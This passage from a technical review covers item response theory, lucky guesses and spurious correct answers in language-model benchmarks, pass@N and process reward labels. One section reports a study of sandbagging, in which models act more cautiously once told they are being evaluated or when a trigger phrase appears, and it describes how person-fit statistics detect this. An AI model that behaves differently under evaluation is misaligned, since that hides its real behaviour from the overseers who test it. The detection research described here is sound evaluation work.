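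When a model must name an option immediately, an evaluator can often read off the probability it gives to each option, which reveals more than whether the answer was right. A model that gives 28% to the right option and 24% to each of the other three gets full credit for choosing the right one, although it is barely doing better than a blind guess. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding 50 respondents whose option probabilities were known to 100 ordinary respondents improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 ordinary respondents.

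The probabilities could reveal near-blind guesses, but a model can be just as confident in a recalled answer as in one it worked out. They are also unavailable in this simple form for models that reason before answering. The scoring format also affects ability estimates. For 22 models with both kinds of data on MMLU, scoring the chosen answer as right or wrong tended to give higher estimates than using the probability of the right option.

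### How a wrong answer key looks like luck

Everything so far assumes that a 1 in the matrix marks a correct answer. Suppose the key to a four-option question lists a wrong option, and that of 100 models, 60 know the real answer and 40 guess blindly. The 60 models that know the answer are all marked wrong, while about 10 of the guessers match the key by chance.

A response curve with a positive slope can't fall as ability rises, so the best fit is almost flat at 10%. Each of the 10 matches then has a squared residual of about 9, well above the usual cut-offs. The ten weak models matched the answer key by luck, but their answers are wrong. In the data, they look like lucky correct answers to a question too hard for every other model.

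Land and Bikel used this reversed pattern to search for bad answer keys. Their benchmarks included factual multiple-choice questions and preference questions, where the test taker picks the best of two or more replies. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 questions that broadly agreed with the overall ranking of models, fixing c at 1/2 or 1/4 and the upper limit d at 1. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted each of 19,164 questions separately, with all four parameters free.

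The free fit was unstable for some questions, so they compared two restricted fits for each one, with d = 1 and d = 0. For 874 questions, d = 0 fit better, which means that models became less likely to match the key as their ability rose. For one of these questions, the preferred reply in the key claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

The earlier figure of 95% wrong keys in the top 200 comes from GPT-5.4, which weighed the arguments of models that agreed and disagreed with each key. The figure for the top 100 is 98%, and both leave out questions that GPT-5.4 considered subjective. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of all 874 flagged questions had a wrong key or were subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. However, GPT-5.4 is itself a strong language model, and the method looks for disagreement among strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly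 changed the ranking, but that wouldn't correct a mistake that most strong models share.

The same pattern can arise when the key is right. Land and Bikel assumed that the keys for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were correct because experts had written and checked them. Their method still flagged 6 of the 165 questions. On these, weak models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. If the keys are right, the weak models' correct answers are lucky guesses, but there is no way to distinguish this case from a wrong key using the response matrix alone.

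Wrong answer keys can also help show whether a model has absorbed answers from the benchmark. Sound reasoning should usually lead away from a wrong key, so a model that keeps agreeing with wrong keys probably got its answers some other way. Land and Bikel found one such case among six reward models, which are trained to score replies. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspicious keys on preference questions, compared with 38% for the others.

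The Skywork model may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which because they had no access to the training data. Either way, this is better evidence of unearned success than an ordinary person-fit flag, because there is a specific reason to think good reasoning would have led to a different answer. But this evidence is available only where someone has found errors in the answer key, and it doesn't show what share of the model's correct answers to the other questions are spurious.

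### What person fit has detected in AI answers

No published study appears to use person fit to find language-model answers that are right for unsound reasons, though researchers have used it on AI answers for other purposes.

Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, wanted to catch students who had a chatbot take their exam. They used a 22-question chemistry test and a 20-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, and had three chatbots from 2024 take each test 20 times. Each rollout can sensibly be treated as one test taker because it covered the whole exam in a single session. The researchers calculated Guttman errors and U3, plus a rescaled version of each. The chatbots had significantly more unusual answer patterns than the human test takers in all 24 comparisons.

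This shows that chatbots and people find different questions hard. Some of the questions contained figures, for example, which might be harder for a chatbot than for a student. The result doesn't show that the chatbots guessed, and there was no reasoning to check because the researchers asked only for final answers. The significance tests also treat 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 independent students. If a chatbot can't read a particular graph, it may miss that question in every run, and the tests would count that one weakness 20 times.

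Song and Hong found the opposite problem, with personas giving much more predictable answers than the human scale implies. They kept the parameters estimated from 6,245 human adults and calculated infit for each of the 14 questions across the personas. The expected value is 1, but 12 questions had values below 0.70. According to their summary, Säuberli and colleagues also found overconfident response patterns when they tried out multiple-choice questions on 18 language models.

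The two findings are compatible. The order of question difficulty was different for the chatbots than for people, while the personas matched the human order but varied too little around it. Both results make it harder to apply a human scale to a model, because a different order of difficulty can make a sound model look suspicious, and too little variation can make a model with bad reasoning look normal.

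Calibrating the questions on language models avoids the comparison with people, but misfit can still have mundane causes. Luo and colleagues found that four of the 15 weakest models on their medical exam did not get steadily worse as questions got harder. A version of CodeLlama got 9.6% of easy questions right and 13.7% of medium ones. The researchers suspect that such models respond to the surface format of a question, but they leave the cause open. They required a single-letter answer and treated anything else as a failure to follow instructions, so formatting errors may explain part of the pattern.

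Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test on unearned successes, in a study of sandbagging, where a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. They used 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and counted each refusal as a correct answer. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which produced additional "correct" answers that did not reflect how the models normally behave.

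In some runs, the instruction applied only to the type of request that the model usually handled worst. The person-fit index lz flagged 90% of these runs. It also flagged 97% of runs where a trigger phrase switched the caution on, but only 35% of runs where the model was cautious throughout. Uniform caution mostly made a model look like an ordinary model with higher ability. The researchers caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs by comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one.

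By analogy, person fit might catch a model that has memorised the answers to a few dozen hard questions. It would probably miss a model that reaches right answers through bad reasoning on every kind of question, and there may be no earlier score from when that model answered honestly to use as a comparison. The experiment also made detection easier, because the prompts changed behaviour drastically and the test was fairly long.

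Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their cut-off at the lowest 10% of lz values among 171 ordinary models. This avoids a correction like the one Sinharay rederived, but 10% of ordinary models then fall below the cut-off whether or not any of them misbehaves.

### Judging a rollout on several criteria

A single right-or-wrong score can't show whether a rollout's answer was lucky, but several scores for the same rollout might. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to train models on medical and scientific tasks that have no single correct answer. Each task comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. GPT-5.5 marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a two-parameter model combines these marks into an estimate of the rollout's quality.

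In this method, a rollout's quality takes the place of a test taker's ability. All the rollouts come from one model, but they differ in quality, and several verdicts on the same rollout can reveal this. A separate network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording, so the method also works on new rubrics. Because criteria differ in difficulty and discrimination, two rollouts with the same number of points can receive different rewards if they met different criteria.

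Averaged over four data sets, training on these rewards raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with training on ordinary rubric points. The evidence for the response model itself is less convincing. Yazdani and colleagues tested whether the other verdicts on a rollout could predict a missing one, using a score on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. When they compared rollouts on the same criterion, their method and a plain average of the other verdicts both scored 65.8%. A single quality score evidently leaves out much of how rollouts differ.

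The method has no guessing parameter and no person-fit test. Both could be useful if the criteria were the steps of a maths solution plus its final answer. The floor of the final-answer criterion would then be the chance of a right answer when the steps are very poor. Suppose a judge finds very poor steps in 200 of 1,000 rollouts on a question, and 50 of those 200 have the right answer. The floor is 25%, a direct estimate of β for the worst rollouts. Rollouts with a single fatal gap may reach the right answer more often.

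Such an estimate needs a quality score based only on the reasoning steps, because otherwise a lucky answer makes the reasoning look better. It also needs enough poor rollouts. Yazdani and colleagues sample eight rollouts per task during training. Perhaps two or three of those would be poor, which is too few to estimate a floor for each question from one training step.

A person-fit test would look for rollouts with an improbable combination of verdicts. Suppose a rollout has four steps and a final answer, with the same difficulties as the five questions in the earlier lz example, so that the answer is the hardest. A rollout that passes the first two steps, fails the next two and still answers correctly has the pattern 11001, which lz did not flag. The squared residual of the correct answer did stand out, but anyone with the verdicts can already see that two steps failed.

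The extra information would be most useful when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge often marks a step as failed even in good solutions, one more failure there is weak evidence of a spurious success. Failing a step that nearly every good solution passes is much stronger evidence. A response model can learn this difference from the other rollouts, whereas a rule that rejects any solution with a failed step treats both failures the same.

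If most rollouts on a question skip the proof and still get the right answer, a right answer without a proof will fit the model, just as correct answers from students who didn't understand the physics fit the curve for question 6 of the Force Concept Inventory. Person-fit indices would then flag few of the spurious successes. The steps also depend on one another, since a wrong equation in step 2 can ruin steps 3 and 4. If three steps each fail 20% of the time, all three fail in 0.8% of rollouts when the failures are independent, but in 20% when one early error always ruins all of them.

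Arkoudas and Batzoglou grade the proof itself, so they don't have to infer quality from an answer. They fit a two-parameter model to the results of 24 language models on proof tasks that a program can check. In one division, o4-mini wrote valid proofs for 6% of the tasks and o3 for 22%, although o4-mini's reported score on the 2025 AIME was 99.5%. The gap between o4-mini's two scores isn't a spurious share, because the AIME and the proof tasks require different things.

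### One ability, independent answers, unrelated models

An ordinary response model describes each test taker with one number, but language models have very uneven strengths. Luo and colleagues found that Kimi K2, ranked 12th overall, was almost one standard deviation better than the top-ranked GPT-5 on questions about communication skills. On a mixed test, that strength could look like lucky guesses. To avoid this, they fitted a separate model to each of 11 medical topics. They first discarded questions that didn't follow the main pattern of their topic, which left 645 of the 1,100. Such screening gives a cleaner scale, but it may also remove some questions that models answer correctly for unusual reasons.

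Safety benchmarks show the same problem. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the abilities Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated, and it took three to explain 77%.

Mathematics, where much of the concern about spurious successes lies, did especially badly in the MMLU data that Takayama and Shimizu analysed. The main component accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 21% in high school mathematics. The fitted slope was zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions, so better models were no more likely to get them right. The models had to answer without writing out any working, so many may have been guessing. Models that reason first could produce quite different results.

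Response models also assume local independence, meaning that once ability is known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. Benchmarks violate this assumption when they contain near copies of a question. RM-Bench, one of the sets that Land and Bikel used, has nine variants of a question about how to beat one's wife at checkers. If a model recalls the answer to one variant, it will probably get them all right, and a person-fit index will count that one recalled answer as several separate unexpected successes.

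A common remedy is to add a testlet effect, an extra parameter for a group of related items. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses one in a model where the test takers are language models that grade students' answers. The study simulated new data from the fitted model and tested whether fitting the model to that data recovered the original parameters. This helps check the software and the sample size, but it can't show that the model describes real graders correctly.

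The models are also related, since many share training data or descend from the same base model. Among Takayama and Shimizu's 6,544 model entries, those derived from Mistral formed a visibly separate branch in a plot of fitted ability against average score. Land and Bikel left out models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. They acknowledge that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent ones.

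This matters most for c, which depends on the weakest models. If abilities follow a normal distribution, about 18 of 114 models are more than one standard deviation below average. For the question with a = 1.5 and b = 1 used earlier, only those 18 have less than a 5% chance of knowing the answer. If 20% of them guess right, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so the true floor could plausibly be from 2% to 38%. If the 18 models come in families of three whose guesses correlate at 0.5, they provide about as much information as nine independent models, and the standard error rises to 13 points.

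Land and Bikel could still find wrong answer keys with fewer models. With 57 models, 97% of their 100 most suspicious questions had wrong keys according to GPT-5.4, and with 15 models, 85% did. But finding a wrong key means noticing that strong models consistently give other answers, which is much easier than measuring how often weak models guess right.

Even a precise c would describe weak models, which are the wrong ones for many purposes. The least capable generative model in Land and Bikel's sample has 0.8 billion parameters, and it may well pick at random on a hard question. A leading model whose reasoning fails on the same question may have ruled out two of the four options first. If its reasoning fails in 200 of 1,000 rollouts and it guesses between the remaining two options each time, there would be about 100 spurious successes, but a floor of 25% taken from the weak models predicts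 only 50.

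## Estimating guessing from repeated attempts at one question

Running one model many times on one question gives an estimate of its success rate but not of its guessing rate, the chance that a guess would be correct. Researchers who use repeated attempts therefore take the guessing rate from elsewhere, usually 1/k for a question with k options, and compare the success rate with it.

### Is the success rate above chance?

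Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate exceeds 1/k. They estimate the probability of this from repeated attempts. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c correct answers in G attempts, the updated distribution of the success rate is Beta(1 + c, 1 + G − c), a curve that gets narrower as G grows. Solvability is the fraction of the area under this curve to the right of 1/k.

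Suppose a model answers a five-option question correctly in 10 of 32 attempts. The distribution is then Beta(11, 23), and 95% of its area lies above 20%, so the solvability is 0.95. This equals the probability that at most 10 of 33 blind guesses would be correct, so solvability is easy to calculate for other counts.

| Correct answers in 32 attempts | Success rate | Solvability with five options |
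|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.95 |

With few attempts, the result depends heavily on the prior. Any five-option question has a solvability of 0.80 before the first attempt, because 80% of possible success rates are above 20%.

Schumann and Riezler checked the estimate on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options. They sampled 32 traces per question from two small Llama 3 models and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the reasoning was sound. Then they grouped the questions by number of correct answers and calculated the fraction of questions in each group with at least one sound trace. They report that solvability closely follows these fractions, but they show this only in a plot and give no measure of the fit. Some agreement is expected because both quantities should rise with the number of correct answers.

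### Solvable questions with spurious answers

Solvability can differ greatly from the share of correct answers that have sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts at a five-option question and guesses blindly in the rest. Its success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, or about 9 correct answers in 32 attempts, which gives a solvability of 0.89. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the 32 traces is sound, but 64% of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

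The AQuA data show the same gap. For 200 questions, Schumann and Riezler collected the traces that led to the correct answer, between 6 and 32 per question. With the smaller Llama model, 79.5% of the questions had at least one sound trace, but a trace picked at random from those for a question was sound only 47.0% of the time. The figures for the larger model were 96.0% and 81.5%.

Solvability can even be high when no trace is sound. A model that always rules out two wrong options of five and then guesses would be right a third of the time, or in about 11 of 32 attempts. Its solvability would be 0.98, and more attempts would bring that closer to 1. Correct answers can also be sound when solvability is low. If a model usually picks a tempting wrong option but reasons soundly to the right one in 3 of 32 attempts, its solvability is 0.08 and all three correct answers are sound.

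### Splitting a success rate into reasoning and guessing

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, directly estimate the share of correct answers that are guesses. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each rollout with the others in its group. The paper applies the equation behind the correction for guessing, p = r + (1 − r)g, to repeated attempts at one question. Here p is the success rate on that question, r is the probability that the model reaches the answer by reasoning, and g is the probability that it gets the answer some other way when it doesn't. With four options, p = 0.4 and g = 0.25, r is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2. The other 0.2 of the success rate comes from guessing, so half of the correct answers are guesses.

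Their definition of g covers every unsound way of reaching the answer, as β does in the accuracy formula. But for multiple-choice questions they set g to 1/k, which covers only blind guesses.

Estimates for single questions are also very noisy. With 16 attempts and p = 0.4, the standard error of p is √(0.4 × 0.6/16), or 0.12. Dividing by 0.75 gives a standard error of about 0.16 for r, nearly as large as r. A model with a true success rate of 0.4 will get between 4 and 9 answers right 88% of the time. Four right answers would imply that all were guesses, while nine would imply that only 26% were. Reducing the standard error of r to 0.05 takes about 170 attempts.

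Pooling 100 such questions reduces the standard error of the average r to about 0.016. Wang, Basu and colleagues apply the formula to whole benchmarks for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They estimate that, before any further training, guesses made up 53.4% of the model's correct answers on AQuA, 30.1% on the mathematics questions in MMLU and 22.8% on SAT mathematics.

Pooling doesn't correct a wrong guessing rate, though. The smaller Llama model got 41.9% of its AQuA attempts right, so by the formula 35% of its correct answers were guesses. GPT-4.1 judged 53% of the Llama model's correct traces unsound. The two figures come from different selections of questions, but we would expect such a gap if unsound traces often do better than blind guesses.

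An analyst who still wants an estimate for each question can use partial pooling, which moves each estimate toward the overall mean. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for models' success rates on 57 problems by fitting a single Beta distribution to all the problems and using it as the prior for each one. If the fitted prior were Beta(2, 6), with a mean of 25%, a problem with 1 correct answer in 16 attempts would get an estimate of 3/24, or 12.5%, instead of 6.25%. Partial pooling usually reduces the noise, but it would also make a question with a real trap look more like the others.

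The precision of a pooled figure depends on whether the analyst cares about these particular questions or about others like them. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case of a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. Rerunning the benchmark gives exactly 50% every time, so there is no sampling error for this set of questions, but a new set could give a different result.

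### Success rates below chance

If p is lower than g, r is negative, which is impossible for a probability. For example, one correct answer in 16 attempts at a four-option question gives r = −0.25. This may be bad luck, since blind guessing produces at most one correct answer in 16 about 6% of the time. Analysts shouldn't round such values up to zero before averaging, because the average r for a model that guessed blindly on every question would then be 0.06 instead of 0.

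Blind guessing is a poor explanation if the model gets only 4 of 64 attempts right, because it would produce a score that low on only about one question in 10,000. The model most likely favors a wrong option, and its wrong answers can help confirm this.

*Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) uses Shannon entropy to measure how evenly students spread their wrong answers over the options. Entropy is highest when the spread is even, as with blind guessing, and lowest when everyone picks the same wrong option. In a standard mechanics test, 88% to 89% of the wrong answers on low-scoring questions with very concentrated errors went to the option that expresses a known misconception.

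Evidence from language models is mixed. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinExam-10K*, gave 17 models multiple-choice questions based on professional finance exams. On 369 hard questions, the most popular wrong option accounted for a median of 92% of the wrong answers, compared with about 60% expected from random choice. But they chose these questions because most models missed them, and they had only one answer per model to each question, so a single model might not keep choosing the same wrong option on repeated attempts. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that models spread their errors about evenly across the wrong options and did not favor the one meant to mislead them.

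A wrong answer key or sound reasoning that ends in the wrong letter would also produce success rates below chance. Wang, Basu and colleagues show a trace in which a model looks for the largest factor of 54,321 below the number itself. The model divides by 3 and correctly gets 18,107, which is option C, but then answers B. (It also wrongly describes 18,107, which is 19 × 953, as prime, but this doesn't affect the result.) The formula has no term for sound reasoning that is marked wrong, so this attempt would lower r.

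The same problems are harder to notice when the success rate is at or above 1/k. Suppose a model chooses a tempting wrong option in 75% of its attempts at a four-option question and reaches the correct answer by sound reasoning in the other 25%. Then p = 0.25 and r = 0, which implies that every correct answer is a guess, although none of them is.

### Guesses that do better than 1/k

Language models can often do better than chance without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models shown only the options beat random guessing on two benchmarks, even when the options include "I don't know". *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) notes that the reason is unclear, since models may remember the questions or infer them from the options. The paper therefore asks whether random guessing is a suitable baseline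 for language models.

One remedy would be to set g to the model's success rate when it sees only the options. If that rate is 35% on a four-option question with p = 0.4, r drops from 0.20 to 0.08, and the share of correct answers that are guesses rises from 50% to 81%. Even this g could be too low, because seeing the question may help the model rule out more options without solving it.

Repeated guesses also may not be independent. A model that is guessing might pick option C every time. If the correct answers to four-option questions are spread evenly across the options, it would be right on every attempt for a quarter of the questions, and the formula would give r = 1 for those.

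*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes a strict test of knowledge that requires ten correct answers in ten attempts at a question. With five options, a model that guessed at random each time would pass on about one question in ten million. But a model that always picks C would pass on every question where C is correct, unless the order of the options changes between attempts. A model would also pass if it repeated a faulty method that happens to give the right answer, like a pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes.

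### Guessing an open answer

Open questions have no fixed number of options k, so the guessing rate depends on which answers are plausible. Wang, Basu and colleagues sorted 7,399 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, by the form of the reference answer. They then estimated how often a random answer of each form would be right.

| Form of the answer | Problems | Share of problems | Chance of guessing it |
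|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 1,806 | 24.4% | 4.76% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 1,701 | 23.0% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 556 | 7.5% | 1.00% |
| One of a few listed possibilities | 46 | 0.6% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 31 | 0.4% | 0.99% |
| All other forms | 3,259 | 44.0% | Treated as 0 |

They class the first five forms as bounded, and these make up 55.95% of the problems in MATH. But averaged over all the problems, the chance of a correct guess is only about 1.5%, even for someone who already knows the form of the answer. The 55.95% includes the second row, whose rate of 1/201, or 0.498%, meets the 0.5% cut-off for "bounded" only after rounding. Without that row, the bounded share would be 33%.

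Some answers are more common than others, so a guesser can do slightly better by choosing common ones. Always answering "2" scores 2.69%. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems. Picking one of the ten at random would score about 2.1% on average, not the 20.6% that Wang, Basu and colleagues give for this strategy.

At such low rates, blind guessing hardly matters on questions that a model often gets right. If p = 0.4 and g = 0.015, only about 2% of the correct answers are guesses. Guessing matters much more when correct answers are rare. If a model is correct once in 16 attempts and the answer is a small whole number, the formula gives a 75% probability that the correct attempt was a guess. These rates also exclude recalled answers, which a model may produce far more often than a blind guesser would.

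### Many attempts at a hard question

Benchmarks often report pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt is an independent guess with success rate g, this is

1 − (1 − g)^N

Even a small g adds up:

| Type of answer | g | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 4.76% | 54% | 99% | 100% |
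| Whole number from −100 to 100 | 0.50% | 8% | 39% | 99% |
| AIME answer, 0 to 999 | 0.10% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

*INFUSER* (2026), which presents a training method, leaves pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@N curves for this reason. Numerical answers can cause the same issue. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every problem at least once. Guessing at random among the 30 values gives a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 attempts.

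Lucky successes can also have a large effect on training. If a problem's answer is a small whole number, blind guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 54% of groups of 16 rollouts. Wang, Basu and colleagues note that GRPO gives a lone correct rollout in such a group a weight of √15, or about 3.9. In an evenly split group, a correct rollout has a weight of 1.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, compared repeated sampling with a baseline that ignores the question and lists the most common answers in the training set, starting with 2, 1 and 3. On 128 MATH problems, a list of 1,000 answers included the correct one for 73% of problems, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct found it within 1,000 attempts for 97%. To measure the improvement over guessing, they applied the correction for guessing with 73% as the guessing rate, which gives 0.24/0.27, or 89%, for Llama.

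The older and weaker Pythia models all did worse than the list once the number of attempts was large enough. Yona and colleagues read ten correct traces from the largest Pythia model and found unsound reasoning in nine. One of the nine concluded from 10 = 4x that x = 5, which happened to be the right answer.

Falling below this baseline doesn't prove that a model is guessing, because the list never repeats an answer and a model often does. A guesser who draws 1,000 times from 1,000 equally likely answers finds the right one only 63% of the time, while a list of all 1,000 always includes it. Yona and colleagues also combined ten answers from Llama with 990 from the list, which solved 91% of the problems. So ten attempts and a list of common answers gave most of the benefit of 1,000 attempts. But Llama may have reached some of its later correct answers by sound reasoning.

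Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting the fraction of problems that a model solves in at least a given share τ of its attempts. They show that pass@N is a weighted average of this fraction over all values of τ, and that low values get more weight as N grows. At N = 1,000, 63% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.1%, which are so low that many lucky guesses count as solutions. On five sets of OMEGA mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the Qwen model solved an average of 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and 1.1% in at least four fifths.

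A high τ excludes most lucky guesses, but it also excludes problems that a model solves soundly once in 20 attempts. A very low τ is hard to test, because a problem with a success rate of 2% has a 52% chance of producing no correct answers in 32 attempts, so 32 failures don't show that the model can never solve it. Ye therefore argues that the data support only a lower bound on the fraction of problems a model can ever solve, and warns against setting a threshold so low that guessing can reach it. On five-option questions, even τ = 0.2 is too low, because a blind guesser's true success rate is 0.2.

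## Process rewards computed from rollouts

Researchers estimate how often a model answers a question correctly by having it attempt the question repeatedly. They can also start the attempts partway through a trace to estimate the probability of success from that point, which is called the prefix value. They use this value to score individual steps without having people read them.

### Scoring a step by its continuations

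A program splits a trace into steps, often at line breaks, and cuts it after the first one. A model, called the completer, then writes several continuations from the cut, each ending in a final answer. The program counts how many match the reference answer, then repeats this for the second step, and so on. For a trace of five steps with eight continuations after each, the results might be:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
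|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label is the fraction of continuations that end correctly. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Most of the drop in the soft label here comes at step 3, but the first error according to the hard labels is at step 4.

Researchers then train a process reward model (PRM) on many such labels to predict the label of the latest step from the question and the steps so far. After training, the PRM can score new traces without continuations or a reference answer. Its scores can help pick the best of several solutions or serve as step-by-step rewards in reinforcement learning.

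The usual training loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average label for similar prefixes. With soft labels, that average is the prefix value v. With hard labels from N continuations, it is 1 − (1 − v)^N, which can be much higher.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to label steps this way. It defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Its completer generated eight continuations from each step of about 440,000 solutions to problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Rewarding each step with the resulting PRM raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

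*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a more efficient procedure. It takes a trace with a wrong answer and samples eight continuations from the middle. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, it looks for the first error in the second half of the trace. Otherwise, it looks in the first half. It keeps halving until one short piece is left, so a trace of 16 pieces needs four checks instead of 16. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations and searches them for errors in turn. It produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the step-by-step method on the same computing budget.

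Weighting a vote among 64 answers by the PRM's scores raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. A plain majority vote reached 67.2%, so the PRM added only about two points.

### Lucky continuations

Suppose that after a wrong step, the completer guesses at random among four options. The wrong step gets a positive hard label if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. Applying the pass@N formula to the partial trace gives a probability of 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%.

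| Type of answer | Average soft label | Positive hard label, 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 4.76% | 18% | 32% | 54% |
| AIME answer, 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

More continuations make this problem worse for hard labels. Soft labels don't grow with the number of continuations, but they settle at the guessing rate instead of zero.

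Wang, Li and colleagues saw something similar when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the human labels 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. The researchers suspected that false positives caused the drop in agreement for hard labels. GSM8K answers are numbers, though, so blind guessing probably wasn't the main cause.

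Lucky continuations can also make a halving search blame a piece far from the error. Suppose a trace of 16 pieces has its error in piece 3, and every continuation from a later point is a blind guess among four options. The search first checks after piece 8, where it finds a continuation that reaches the correct answer 90% of the time and moves on to the second half. If the same happens after pieces 12, 14 and 15, it blames piece 16. The chance of this is 0.9^4, or 66%. Luo and colleagues state that their search assumes no false positives or negatives, and they drop questions that are too easy or too hard for the model to reduce both.

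### A high prefix value doesn't make a step correct

Guessing is only one way for a step's label to be wrong. Here are some possible results from eight continuations:

| Latest step | What the completer does next | Correct continuations | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Usually finishes the solution | 7 | 1 |
| Right | Can't do the rest of the problem | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Often notices the mistake and repairs it | 5 | 1 |
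| Wrong | Guesses among four options | 2 | 1 |
| Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | Writes 1/4 every time | 8 | 1 |

The soft label is no help in the last case, where the prefix value is 1.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. They compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K, a large set of maths solutions that people labelled step by step. Depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations, the hard labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. Using a stronger model didn't fix this. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% agreement, and a maths model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

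To account for repaired errors, they have a second model read the successful continuations and discount any that explicitly correct the step in question. When a 14-billion-parameter model did the reading, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. A continuation that ignores the earlier working and guesses doesn't explicitly correct anything, so it would still count in the step's favour.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined where rollout labels go wrong by comparing labels from four small completers with human labels on ProcessBench. This benchmark has 3,400 traces, and the task is to find the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. Labels that placed the first error too early were mostly on questions that the completer rarely solved. Labels from a stronger Qwen completer tended to place it too late on questions that the completer usually solved, presumably because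 it corrected the mistake.

Both problems depend on the completer's ability, so Ding and colleagues divide a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) use a similar ratio in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* and count a step as correct if the ratio is above 0.5. They chose this threshold after examining 1,000 steps from PRM800K, some of which led to a correct continuation even though people had marked them wrong.

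The ratio handles some guesses well. If a completer solves a four-option question 80% of the time but has to guess after a wrong step, the ratio is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, and the step counts as wrong. If the completer was guessing from the start, the ratio is 0.25/0.25 = 1 and every step counts as correct. *SCAN* mostly avoids this case by labelling only questions on which the completer does well.

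Continuations can still help estimate the spurious share once someone has found a wrong step. Suppose 28 of 128 continuations from such a step repair the error and the other 100 build on it. If 15 of those 100 reach the right answer, then β, the probability of a correct answer after unsound reasoning, is about 15% for this error. Guessing models have to assume β or extrapolate it from weak respondents. But somebody has to read the trace to find the error, and then read the continuations to see which repaired it.

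### Rollout labels against a judge and against people

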